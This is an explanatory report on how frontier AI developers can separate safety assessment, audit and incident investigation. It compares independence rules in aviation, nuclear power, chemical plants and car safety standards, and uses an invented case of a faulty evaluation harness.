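# Separating safety assessment, audit and incident investigation inside AI developers

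## What safety assessment, audit and incident investigation are

A company that works with a hazardous technology has to judge whether its plans are safe enough, check that its safety rules work in practice and, when something goes wrong, find out why. Safety engineers call these jobs safety assessment, audit and incident investigation. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the same three jobs.

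A safety assessment is a judgement, made before or during an activity, about whether its risks are acceptable and its safeguards sufficient. An audit is a check by people who did not do the work on whether staff follow the company's safety processes and whether those processes are effective. An incident investigation is an inquiry into what happened in an unwanted event, why it happened, and what should change.

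| | Safety assessment | Audit | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this model or activity safe enough, with these safeguards? | Do people follow the safety process, and does it work? | What happened, why, and what should change? |
| Time | Before training, internal use or release; again after a major change | On a planned cycle, or after a trigger such as a new release | After an unwanted event, including one that did no harm |
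| Object | The model, its safeguards and the setting of its use | Procedures, controls and decisions | One event and the chain of causes behind it |
| Evidence | Test results, attempts to defeat the safeguards, studies of likely misuse | Records, approvals, minutes, interviews | Logs, software versions, accounts from those present |
| Product | A reasoned judgement that the risk is or is not acceptable | Findings against a stated rule or standard | An account of causes, with recommendations |
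| Who acts on it | Whoever decides on release | The managers who own the process, and the board | Every unit that could repeat the failure |

Usage outside this scheme varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer, so an audit is one kind of assessment. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives "assessment" two senses and places audits under the one from quality management. So when a developer announces an "outside assessment", readers cannot tell from the word alone whether outsiders judged the model safe, ran a single test or checked some paperwork.

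### How a frontier developer works

Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. The developer is the company that trained it from scratch or significantly extended its abilities. Inside such a company, research teams look for better methods, mostly using small models. Training teams apply the methods at full scale, then train the resulting model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Evaluation teams test what the model can do, including whether it can do things the company hopes it cannot, such as help someone build a weapon. Security teams protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), control access and watch for intrusions.

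An executive or a committee then decides on release. Most large developers have a safety framework to guide that decision, a set of published rules for testing models against risk thresholds and for what happens when a model reaches one. Waiting until public release to consider risks is late, however, because employees may use a model for months beforehand. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it is never released.

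The board sits above the executives, and in many large companies in other industries an internal audit unit reports to it on whether governance, risk management and controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what such a unit could examine at an AI developer into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behaviour. At the level of the surrounding systems, they would examine access controls, monitoring and incident response, and at the governance level, release gates, escalation routes and board oversight. According to the paper, findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest.

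### Assessment, capability evaluation and red-teaming

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, an assessor still has to judge whether it is safe to release. That depends on how the tasks compare with real attacks, who will have access to the model, whether the safeguards will hold, and what the company has said it will do at that score. Red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards, also leaves a judgement to the assessor. If a red team reports that it found no way through in two weeks, the assessor must decide how far to rely on that result.

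The IAEA distinguishes analysis from assessment for nuclear plants. Its glossary describes analysis as study aimed at understanding a subject, and assessment as providing the basis for deciding "whether or not something is satisfactory". One assessment may draw on several analyses. In AI, test results tend to get the attention because they are numbers, and people can easily treat a low number as if it were the judgement that should follow it.

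Assessment is also repeated throughout a system's life. The same glossary lists 13 stages in the life of a nuclear facility at which people carry out or update a safety assessment, from the choice of site through modifications and changes of ownership to the site's final release from control. The equivalent stages for an AI developer are before a large training run, before internal use, before release, and after any change to the model or to the tools it can reach. These stages are much closer together than those of a nuclear facility. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models were coming out roughly every 110 days.

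### Audit and repeated assessment

The chemical industry, which relies on automatic systems to shut a plant down before an accident, distinguishes between safety audits and safety assessments. Chemical Processing's *Don't Confuse a Functional Safety Audit with a Functional Safety Assessment*, an article by a safety manager at the engineering company ABB, explains the difference. The auditor checks that procedures exist, are suitable and up to date, and that people follow them. The assessor, not the auditor, judges whether the shutdown system is good enough, using the audit findings as one of the inputs. Staff from a quality department can therefore run the audit, while an assessment team needs at least one senior person who is competent in the field.

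One of the article's examples shows why a company needs both audit and safety assessment. Engineers calculating how often a shutdown system will fail when the plant needs it enter hardware failure rates that are too low, so the system appears more reliable than it is. A reviewer who checks only that the calculation exists and has the right signatures will find nothing wrong, but an assessor who knows the hardware may see that the inputs are implausible. The author, a practitioner, writes from his own experience that audits would almost certainly miss errors of this kind. He gives no counts, but the example shows how it could happen.

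Under the IAEA definition, an audit examines whether procedures are adequate, whether people follow them, and how effectively they carry them out. An auditor may therefore report that everyone followed a procedure but that the procedure was poor. The auditor is still examining the procedure, whereas a safety assessor examines the plant or the model.

An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current international guidance, lists several possible criteria, including published standards, the law and the organisation's own policies. For a frontier developer, the obvious choice is its safety framework. A vague framework is easy to satisfy, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own claims. They list useful evidence beyond formal documents, including approval emails, request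 tickets, decision logs, board minutes and interviews with the staff who run a process.

### Investigation, incident response and blame

Incident response is the urgent work of detecting an event, stopping it and containing the damage. Responders cut off access, shut systems down and restore them from clean copies. They often need to know only enough about the cause to stop the event. Investigators work more slowly to find out why the event was possible. The two jobs can conflict, because a responder who wipes and restores a machine may erase traces that an investigator needs.

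Some of those traces exist only if somebody decided beforehand to keep them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. It recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. Each kind of record helps investigators examine a different possible cause: how the developer built the system, the circumstances of its use (such as a malicious web page), or the agent's misreading of its task. Public reports of an incident rarely contain enough information to tell these causes apart.

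An investigation also differs from an inquiry into blame. In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) makes preventing future accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation. Investigators must keep their work separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding, and an independent authority must conduct or control it so that no outside interest can interfere with the finding of causes. The regulation's definition of "causes" includes actions and omissions, so a report can still record that an engineer skipped a check, but someone else must decide whether the engineer deserves a penalty.

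Definitions of "incident" differ in how much harm an event must do before it calls for investigation. Aviation rules define an incident as any occurrence short of an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". The OECD uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Ezell and colleagues say their method also works for hazards. The broader aviation definition is more useful inside a company because it lets people learn from a failure before anyone gets hurt.

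### The broken test harness

An invented case shows how safety assessment, audit and incident investigation fit together. A developer tests a new model on a set of hacking tasks. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of them. The model solves 12 per cent, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. But the test harness, the software that gives the model each task, carries out its commands and returns the results, was faulty. Since a recent update it had been cutting long results short, so the model never saw information it needed. Six weeks after release, an outside researcher tries similar tasks with different software, and the model solves 60 per cent.

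Before the release, the assessor had to judge whether the model was safe enough with ordinary safeguards. Since the answer rested largely on one score, she had reason to ask whether the score was credible. She could check whether an older, weaker model did better on the same tasks, and read the transcripts to see whether the model lacked the skill or was working from half a page of output. A good assessor might well have caught the fault at this point.

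An auditor would start from the framework and check what it required before a score could count, who did that work, and where it was recorded. Suppose the rules required the evaluation team only to run the tasks and file the result, and the team did so. An auditor who checked only compliance would report no gap, but one who also checked effectiveness would report that the rules include no step that could expose a harness that makes strong models look weak. The auditor can reach this valuable finding without learning that this particular harness was broken.

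The investigator starts after the researcher's result, by which time responders should have tightened the safeguards and begun searching six weeks of logs for misuse. The investigator has to explain how the developer came to base a release decision on a false score. The IAEA's scheme of causes, written for nuclear plants, fits this case fairly well. The observed cause is that the harness cut the results short during the test. The direct cause is the weakness that made this happen, a limit that someone added in the update, perhaps to save money, and that nobody noticed. The root cause is the failure to detect that weakness and the reasons for that failure. Perhaps the team never ran a model of known ability through the harness after an update because nobody had been given that job. In the IAEA's terms, removing the limit is a repair, and making that check a condition of every valid score is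 a remedy. The investigator would also want a list of every other score the harness has produced since the update and every other team that uses it.

Now suppose that a single engineer does all of this. She wrote the update, ran the test and judged the model safe to release. Later her manager asks her to audit the evaluation process and, after the researcher's result, to investigate. She is then in a position of self-review, judging work that she did, approved or advised on. As assessor she trusts the harness because she built it. As auditor she checks her own records against rules that she may have drafted. As investigator she has to consider that the root cause was her own decision to skip a check. Even if she is honest, she may still miss it, because she still mistakenly believes that the harness works. The Chemical Processing article describes it as a familiar finding that the author,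 reviewer and approver of a safety document are the same person.

But the engineer knows the harness better than anyone, and might find the fault in an afternoon when someone unfamiliar with it would need weeks. Companies expect people to examine their own work, and the IAEA treats self-assessment by managers as a routine and continuing duty. It adds independent assessment by people who took no direct part in the work, so that the managers' view is not the only one.

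Giving the jobs to different people may not be enough, because the assessor, the auditor and the investigator could all still report to the executive responsible for the release date or depend on the evaluation team's budget. Each further step of separation takes money and scarce expertise, and moves the people who judge the system further from the people who know it. A developer therefore has to decide which of these jobs may share people, managers or budgets, and what it loses by letting them.

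## What makes one function independent of another

Suppose the developer with the broken harness appoints a second engineer to audit its evaluation process. She did not write the update or run the test, so she is not reviewing her own work. But she is hardly independent of the head of evaluation, who is responsible for the work she checks and who also hired her, sets her pay and decides which records she may see.

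### The parts of independence

Independence has several parts, and a company can grant or withhold each one separately. Using different people keeps reviewers from assessing their own work but does little else. Giving the reviewer a different manager stops the head of evaluation from setting her priorities or softening her draft. But if both managers answer to the same executive, that executive can still put pressure on her through her own manager. She also needs a budget, because rerunning a test takes computing time and engineers. If she has to borrow them from the evaluation team, the team can keep putting off her request without ever refusing it.

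An executive who can appoint and dismiss the chief auditor may influence her without ever threatening her, and may have picked someone agreeable to begin with. A reviewer also needs access to evidence, because without it she can judge only what the evaluation team chooses to tell her, though access does not protect her from pressure.

The right to take a finding to the board matters when executives would rather not hear it. If the board would rather not hear it either, the right to publish becomes important. Companies have reason to withhold the right to publish from their own staff, since a report on a safety failure may describe weaknesses an attacker could use.

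It also has to be clear whom the reviewer is independent of. An auditor who doesn't depend on the evaluation team may still depend on the security team, whose access controls she is due to examine.

### Separation of duties and redundancy

Separation of duties guards against one person's dishonesty or carelessness by requiring more than one person to complete a risky act. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. An AI developer could require two people to agree before anyone copies a model's weights out of secure storage or gives an agent under test access to the internet.

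Separation of duties limits what people can do, for example by requiring a second person to approve a request, but it does not guarantee that the second person judges the request. They may approve it because a colleague asked them to, or because they share a manager who wants it done quickly. Independence of judgement concerns whether pressures like these could bias someone's conclusions. An auditor can have full independence of judgement without the power to approve or block anything.

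Redundancy means doing the same check twice. It catches random slips, such as a mistyped number, but not errors that come from something both checks share. In the harness case, a second engineer who ran the same tasks through the same software would also have got 12 per cent, and the agreement would have made the score look more reliable than it was. Requiring two signatures on the release would not have helped either if both signatories relied on that score.

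### How safety engineers grade independence

Functional safety engineers design the automatic systems that stop machinery from hurting people. Their general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, sorts safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure climbs too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives the failure probabilities for functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average. When called on, a SIL 1 function may fail between one time in 100 and one time in 10, and a SIL 4 function between one time in 100,000 and one time in 10,000.

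The more reliable the function has to be, the further the assessor must stand from the people who built it. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's first edition, sets out the minimum independence of the assessor as follows:

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended for familiar designs | Not recommended | Not recommended |
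| Independent department | No recommendation | Highly recommended for new or complex designs | Highly recommended for familiar designs | Not recommended |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended for new or complex designs | Highly recommended |

A company that settles for less than the recommended level should record its reasons. "New or complex" here means five factors in the draft: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology, and a lack of standardised features. The table in the 2010 edition follows the same pattern, and *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the industrial control system maker Yokogawa, explains it.

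A parallel table in the draft grades independence by how severe the consequences of a failure would be. An independent person is enough if a failure would cause a minor injury, but the draft calls for an independent organisation if it would kill very many people. The IEC wrote the draft for electronic safety systems, and nobody can assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a frontier model in the same way. Still, all five factors that justify more independence apply to a new frontier model, and the worst outcomes that developers test for, such as help with building a weapon, belong at the severe end of the scale.

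An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the scheme for US mines and called this level a "third party". Their definition includes a division or subsidiary, as long as it is separate from those responsible for the work "by management and other resources". The IEC draft also accepts an internal unit with its own management and resources, though a company without enough expertise may have to bring in outsiders even for the lower levels of independence.

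For cars, ISO (2018) sets out four levels of independence in ISO 26262, its functional safety standard for road vehicles:

- I0: the company should do the check and, if it does, someone other than the author of the work must carry it out.
- I1: the company must do the check, again using someone other than the author.
- I2: the checker must come from outside the team that did the work and must not report to the same direct superior.
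- I3: the checker must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority.

The level depends on the check and on the hazard. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how often people face it, how well a driver could control it and how severe the injuries would be. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. The following rows show how the required independence varies:

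| Check | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case (the argument that the system is safe) | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the test strategy | – | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Functional safety audit | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

In the car industry, the review of the hazard analysis needs the highest level of independence even when the analysis finds almost no hazard. This is probably because the analysis determines how strict all later checks are, so a team that underrates a hazard also loosens the checks on its own work. Capability tests play the same role in many AI safety frameworks. In the harness case, a low score meant ordinary safeguards. Under the car industry's rule, the most independent reviewer available would have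 had to check that score, however low it was.

The audit and assessment rows are identical. The standard requires the auditor and the assessor to be independent of the developers and of project management, but not of each other, and a note allows a company to combine the two checks.

### Competence and indirect influence

In *Independence and Safety*, an essay on robotaxis, Koopman considers the I0 to I3 levels a start but thinks they assume too much about how companies behave. He calls a safety review independent only if the reviewers are technically competent to do it and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer, beyond their duty to exercise sound professional judgement.

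Reviewers need technical competence to be independent. A reviewer who cannot follow the technical argument has to take the engineers' word for it, and a company that wants an approval can get one by choosing such a reviewer. Koopman gives the example of a review board for a machine-learning system whose members are strong on operations or system safety but know little about the particular problems of machine learning. He expects the board as a whole, rather than each member, to cover every relevant subject.

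To illustrate the effect of incentives, Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will earn a huge bonus if the robotaxi launches on time and has promised to fire any assessor who refuses to sign. He admits that this case is extreme and that a fraction of the pressure would probably be enough to sway an assessor. Other influences don't appear on an organisation chart and can sway an assessor without anyone telling her to approve. She may be a close friend of the person whose work she reviews, or hold stock options worth a few million dollars that will be worthless if the company misses its date.

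Koopman points to some practical remedies in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Reviewers must disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must not have worked on the engineering, and for life-critical systems an outside body must accredit their independence.

A company also has to decide what happens when the reviewer says no. Management might treat the answer as a veto, as a list of things to fix before release, or as advice it can ignore. Koopman favours a firm requirement for a positive assessment before release, because pressure on managers to meet a date would then also be pressure to pass the assessment. That would work only if the assessor already had some protection, since otherwise the managers' easiest way to pass would be to pressure her. Koopman offers arguments rather than data, and they don't fully support his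 opening claim that safety does not happen without independent oversight. His definition is still useful because it rules out reviewers who would pass at I3.

### The Three Lines Model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk using the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) adopted it in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", which were operational management, risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit (CPA Québec, *Corporate Governance*). When the IIA (2020) announced a revision, it dropped the word "defense", reasoning that decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities. Some had also complained that companies drew the lines so rigidly that everyone kept to their own role, according to Accounting Today's *IIA updates Three Lines Model to stress risk management and governance*.

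In the revised model, the lines are roles, and one team or even one person may sometimes combine them. People in the first line deliver the product and own its risks. People in the second line provide risk management expertise, and monitor and challenge the first. The IIA counts both as part of management, and describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A chief risk officer may therefore report directly to the board and still lack an auditor's independence.

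Internal audit, the third line, has every part of independence except the right to publish. The board hires and dismisses the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets her without management present. She has unrestricted access to people, resources and data. She may report administratively to a senior manager, but her main reporting line runs to the board. The I3 level in ISO 26262 covers management and resources, and the standard separately gives every checker access to information and tools, but the I3 definition does not cover who appoints the checker or whether she can go to the board. How well a board protects the auditor depends on the board itself, and the IIA notes that in some countries the chief executive may chair it.

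In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) applied the three-lines model to an AI company. The first line is the research and product teams, with responsibility running up through their managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. These teams identify risks, estimate them partly through dangerous-capability tests, and assess the safeguards. The second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance team. The third is an internal audit team whose head reports to the board's audit committee. Schuett wrote that medium-sized research labs usually had no internal audit team, and that big technology companies had one but often neglected the risks that AI poses to society.

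The first line therefore starts the safety assessment, the second supports and challenges it, and the third carries out audits. Technical safety teams are harder to assign to a line. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving them second-line duties, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But their members often know the most about how to test a model, so a company that follows his advice will have to find or train other people who can challenge a test result.

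Incident investigation does not clearly belong to any of the three lines. In Schuett's account of the three roles, public incident databases are a source of ideas about what might go wrong, and the second line might track the number of incidents, but he does not assign anyone to find out why an incident happened. The IIA comes closer in a footnote that lists investigation among the other third-line roles that some organisations recognise, either inside internal audit or separate from it. The IIA also includes forensic services in the advice that internal auditors can offer. A company could base an investigation unit on either, but the model does not specify where the unit should sit or what powers it should have.

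The three lines of defence model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model, but he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. One criticism he reports is that the model can give a false sense of security, because dividing responsibility among several people may leave nobody in charge.

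### Hard cases

An auditor who designed an evaluation process last year, while she worked on the evaluation team, would be auditing partly her own work if she audited it now. This is true even if she has every protection that internal audit can offer, including a chief whom only the board can dismiss. The IIA wants a qualified third party, rather than internal audit, to provide assurance on any activity for which internal audit is or recently was responsible. It does not define "recently", and the rule concerns the audit function's responsibilities, so it may not cover work that an auditor did on another team. It is also unclear whether advising on a process compromises independence, because the IIA lets internal auditors advise on the design of new processes. Koopman is stricter about outside consultants, who in his view can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but not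 both. The safest course is to give the audit to someone else and interview the auditor who designed the process as a witness, since she knows the reasons for its design.

Suppose an investigator works in her own department, with her own budget and no say over releases, but her annual bonus depends on the next model shipping in March. She could satisfy I3, but she fails Koopman's test because she may lose money if she finds that the cause of last month's incident is still present in the new model. The company can easily fix this by tying her bonus to something else. Share ownership is harder to address. Employees of young technology companies often own shares, so an internal investigator may lose money from a finding that delays a release even if her salary is fixed. Disclosing her shares helps a little, but for the most serious events the company may need to put someone with no stake in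 its value in charge.

A separate team with no access to logs is free from influence but has no way to reach good conclusions. Both functional safety standards give assessors access to the people involved, as well as to information and tools. Without the tools, no reviewer could have tested the broken harness. Partial access can be worse than none if the team does not realise that it is partial. Schuett reports a similar criticism of the Three Lines Model, that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

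Separate managers, budgets and routes to the board help least when two teams rely on the same AI model as a reviewer. Suppose the assessors and the auditors each have too many test transcripts to read, so both use the same model to flag anything suspicious. If that model fails to detect that the test harness has cut a result short, both teams will miss it, and the second review adds no protection against that error. The problem would be worse if the reviewing model were closely related to the model under test, or if the evaluation team wrote the reviewing model's instructions.

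ISO uses "independence" to mean organisational independence, which these two teams have. The IEC draft has a more useful rule for this case, which is that tools used in design or assessment should themselves be assessed, to a degree that depends on their effect on safety. For an AI reviewer, that could mean planting known faults in a set of transcripts and counting how many it finds. The two teams could also use models from different developers, but models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Each team would therefore need people to read a random sample of the transcripts that its model had passed.

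## How aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry divide the work

Airlines, nuclear power stations and chemical plants all have to carry out safety assessments, audits and incident investigations, and governments have long had rules about who may do each. None of the main rules requires a company to have a separate department for each job. The airline and nuclear rules do bar people from auditing work they are responsible for, which costs a company much less than a new department. The US rule for chemical plants doesn't include this restriction.

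### Airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards that its member states put into national law. One of these, Annex 19, covers safety management. Its newest text, in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), applies from 26 November 2026. Airlines and other aviation companies must run a safety management system, which ICAO defines as a systematic approach to managing safety, including the necessary structures, responsibilities and procedures. The definition lets each company choose its own organisational structure. ICAO's examples of safety data sources include investigations, audits and safety studies, which are separate activities that supply the same system. ICAO's *Guidance Material* page refers companies to the Safety Management Manual (Doc 9859) for practical advice.

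The EU's rules for airlines are more specific. They start with a short binding provision, ORO.GEN.200. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC), which describe one way to meet the rule, and "guidance material" (GM), which explains it. An airline may propose another way to comply. The United Kingdom kept these provisions when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes them. The binding text, UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, requires the airline to identify hazards, evaluate them, manage the risks and verify that its actions work. It makes one executive, the accountable manager, directly accountable for safety.

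Operational staff do much of the safety assessment. Larger airlines have a safety manager, but under UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system* her task is to "facilitate" hazard identification and analysis. The airline can also set up a safety action group to assess how an operational change would affect safety. Under UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, this group consists of managers, supervisors and other staff from the operational areas, so the people who will have to work with a change also help to judge it. They follow a formal process under UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system*, analysing how likely and how severe an occurrence would be, assessing whether that is tolerable, and controlling the risk.

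At an airline, auditing belongs to a compliance monitoring function with its own manager. According to EASA, this manager should have direct access to the accountable manager and access to all parts of the airline. She should not be one of the managers nominated to supervise operational areas, such as the head of flight operations. She may carry out every audit herself or appoint auditors from inside or outside the company. To keep audits independent, the airline should use "personnel not responsible for the function, procedure or products being audited". This restriction is in EASA's acceptable means of compliance (AMC), one layer below the binding rule.

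One person may be both an airline's safety manager and its compliance monitoring manager, as long as the accountable manager gives both functions enough resources. But compliance monitoring also covers the airline's management system procedures, and the safety manager is responsible for the safety management system. A person who holds both posts can schedule an audit of that system, but a colleague or outside auditor has to carry it out.

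Airlines may also use an outside firm to audit their contractors. EASA sets stricter conditions for this than for an airline's own auditors. The airline must show that the firm is independent and its auditors impartial, that they work on site, and that they can see data and facilities in as much detail as they need. The airline must also have access to the full audit report, and it remains responsible for its contractors whatever the report concludes.

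An airline's internal investigations are part of its safety management system. EASA lists incident investigation and reporting among the contents of the airline's safety management manual, alongside hazard identification. The companion guidance for companies that manage aircraft maintenance, UK CAA's *GM1 CAMO.A.200 Management system*, treats internal investigation and safety risk management as separate processes within one management system. Auditors may not audit their own work, but these provisions set no equivalent rule for investigators. A separate EU regulation, No 376/2014, requires each organisation to designate one or more people to handle occurrence reports independently. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress an awkward report, but an organisation can comply by designating just one person. The most serious cases go to a state accident investigation body.

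### Air traffic control

In 2000 the European agency for air navigation adopted a rule for the organisations that run air traffic control. EUROCONTROL's *Use of Safety Management Systems by ATM Service Providers* (2000), known as ESARR 3, is only a few pages long and separates the safety jobs more clearly than the airline rules do. The provider has to:

- assess the risks of its operations and of any change to them, and reduce those risks where necessary;
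- immediately investigate occurrences with significant safety implications, and correct what needs correcting;
- carry out safety surveys as a matter of routine;
- spread the lessons from investigations and other safety work widely, among both managers and operational staff.

ESARR 3 puts risk assessment and occurrence investigation under the heading "safety achievement", surveys under "safety assurance" and the sharing of lessons under "safety promotion". Assessment and investigation share a heading because both lead directly to changes in the service, while surveys give managers assurance about it.

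A safety survey is broader than an audit. It confirms that staff follow the safety management system and also recommends improvements and assures managers that activities in their areas are safe. A survey team may therefore do some of an auditor's work and some of an assessor's on the same visit.

The rule's only structural requirement is that the function responsible for the safety management system should be independent of line management "wherever possible" and accountable directly to the top of the organisation. Small providers that cannot manage this must add some other independent check. The rule does not assign any of the four duties to a particular post or department, or forbid people to survey their own work. The EU has since moved air traffic safety management into its own legislation, now Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373.

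### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants have worked under the same basic quality rule since 1970. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, which engineers call Appendix B, has 18 criteria covering work from design and purchasing to repairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress charged with licensing the plants, last amended the appendix in March 2026.

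The company that wants a licence writes the safety assessment. It submits a preliminary safety analysis report when it applies to build a plant and a final one when it applies to operate the plant. Appendix B requires that the people who verify a design are not the people who produced it, though they may work for the same organisation. It also bars inspectors from inspecting work they did themselves and auditors from auditing areas where they have direct responsibilities.

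Some of the criteria also deal with errors that a second person would repeat. A company can verify a design by reviewing it, by using a different or simpler method of calculation, or by testing. If it relies on a test alone to verify a feature, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. A different method may expose a mistake that repeating the original calculation would miss. In the harness case, that would have meant running the tasks through other software.

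Another criterion requires the plant to check and calibrate its measuring and testing devices at set intervals. The harness was such a device, but the developer had no rule requiring anyone to calibrate it.

Under Appendix B, the original designers, who know why the system looks as it does, still approve any later change to the design unless the company designates another organisation. Other people, who have no stake in defending the design, verify the changed version.

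Quality assurance staff check that the whole programme works. They must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that managers have carried them out. They must report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The organisation "may take various forms", as long as these staff have this authority and freedom.

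This tests how an organisation works, so two companies with very different organisation charts could both pass. It is also harder to check than a rule about reporting lines. An inspector can see on paper that the head of quality reports to the chief executive, but to find out whether she is free from schedule pressure, he has to know what happened the last time she wanted to delay something. Appendix B helps by providing for hold points, which are stages beyond which work may not continue without a designated representative's consent. If a company puts its hold points in writing, an inspector can check whether work ever continued past one without consent.

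The appendix is much less strict about who investigates. When something significant goes wrong, the company must determine the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report both to management. The appendix does not bar the designers of a failed pump from investigating the failure. This criterion also does not require the plant to tell other plants what went wrong, a gap that mattered at Three Mile Island in 1979.

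The IAEA's international requirements for nuclear management, GSR Part 2, combine self-assessment with independent assessment of the management system, as the agency's glossary does.

There is some evidence that independent quality staff, though they can report problems, cannot make up for managers' lack of competence. An NRC study of quality problems in nuclear plant construction attributed them partly to poor management, which it traced partly to project teams with little experience of building such plants. The study also found that the NRC's own licensing and inspection had not adequately screened applicants for their ability to manage a project. It recommended that companies treat quality assurance as a management tool and "not a substitute for management", and proposed comprehensive third-party audits.

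### Chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 1992) issued a rule to prevent catastrophic releases, or limit their effects, at workplaces that handle large amounts of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has separate paragraphs for assessment, investigation and audit, each with its own deadline.

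In the assessment, called a process hazard analysis, a team examines what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it, and what would follow if those controls failed. The team must have expertise in engineering and process operations, and include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and one member who knows the method of analysis. A team with the same qualifications must update the analysis at least every five years. New plants must also pass a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter the process. The review confirms, among other things, that the company has carried out the hazard analysis and resolved its recommendations.

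The employer must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one, which includes near misses. The investigation must begin within 48 hours. The team must include at least one person who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. The other members need the knowledge and experience to investigate thoroughly. Their report lists the factors that contributed to the incident and any recommendations, and the employer reviews it with all staff whose jobs are relevant to the findings.

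At least every three years, the employer must certify that it has evaluated its compliance with the rule, to verify that its procedures are adequate and that people follow them. At least one person who knows the process carries out the audit. The employer then has to respond to each finding and document that it has corrected the deficiencies.

The rule does not require the people who do these jobs to be independent. One engineer could design a process, sit on the team that analyses its hazards, help investigate a leak, and then carry out the compliance audit alone. A non-binding appendix recommends that the leader of a hazard analysis be impartial, but it still describes a team that draws on people who know how the work is done. Other standards may require independence for some equipment on the same site, such as the IEC's grades of independence for automatic shutdown systems.

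OSHA's rule is stronger on knowledge and access. It requires each of the three jobs to involve someone who knows the process. The employer must give assessors, investigators and auditors all the information they need, including trade secrets, though it may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. AI developers also have secrets, and a similar rule would stop them from citing secrecy to keep their own investigators away from the evidence.

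The rule also connects investigation to assessment. Each hazard analysis must identify earlier incidents in the process it covers that could have been catastrophic. Employers must keep investigation reports for five years, which is also the longest permitted gap between analyses, so a team updating an analysis should have every report written since the last one.

### The rules compared

| | Airlines (EU) | Air traffic control (ESARR 3) | Nuclear power (US) | Chemical plants (US) |
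|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Operational staff, with help from the safety manager | The provider; no post named | The licence applicant; other people verify the design | A team that includes an employee who knows the process |
| Who audits | The compliance monitoring manager or auditors she appoints | The provider, through routine surveys; no post named | Trained staff with no direct responsibility for the area | At least one person who knows the process |
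| Who investigates inside the company | The airline, within its safety management system | The provider; no post named | The company; no post named | A team that includes someone who knows the process |
| Ban on self-review | Audits and inspections | None | Design verification, inspections and audits | None |
| Roles that must stay apart | Compliance monitoring manager and heads of operational areas | Safety management and line management, "wherever possible" | None beyond the bans on self-review | None |
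| Route to the top | Direct access to the accountable manager | Accountable to the highest level | Direct access to the necessary level of management | None specified |
| Timing | Scheduled audits | Routine surveys; immediate investigation | Periodic audits; prompt correction | Analysis every 5 years; investigation within 48 hours; audit every 3 years |
| Three departments required | No | No | No | No |

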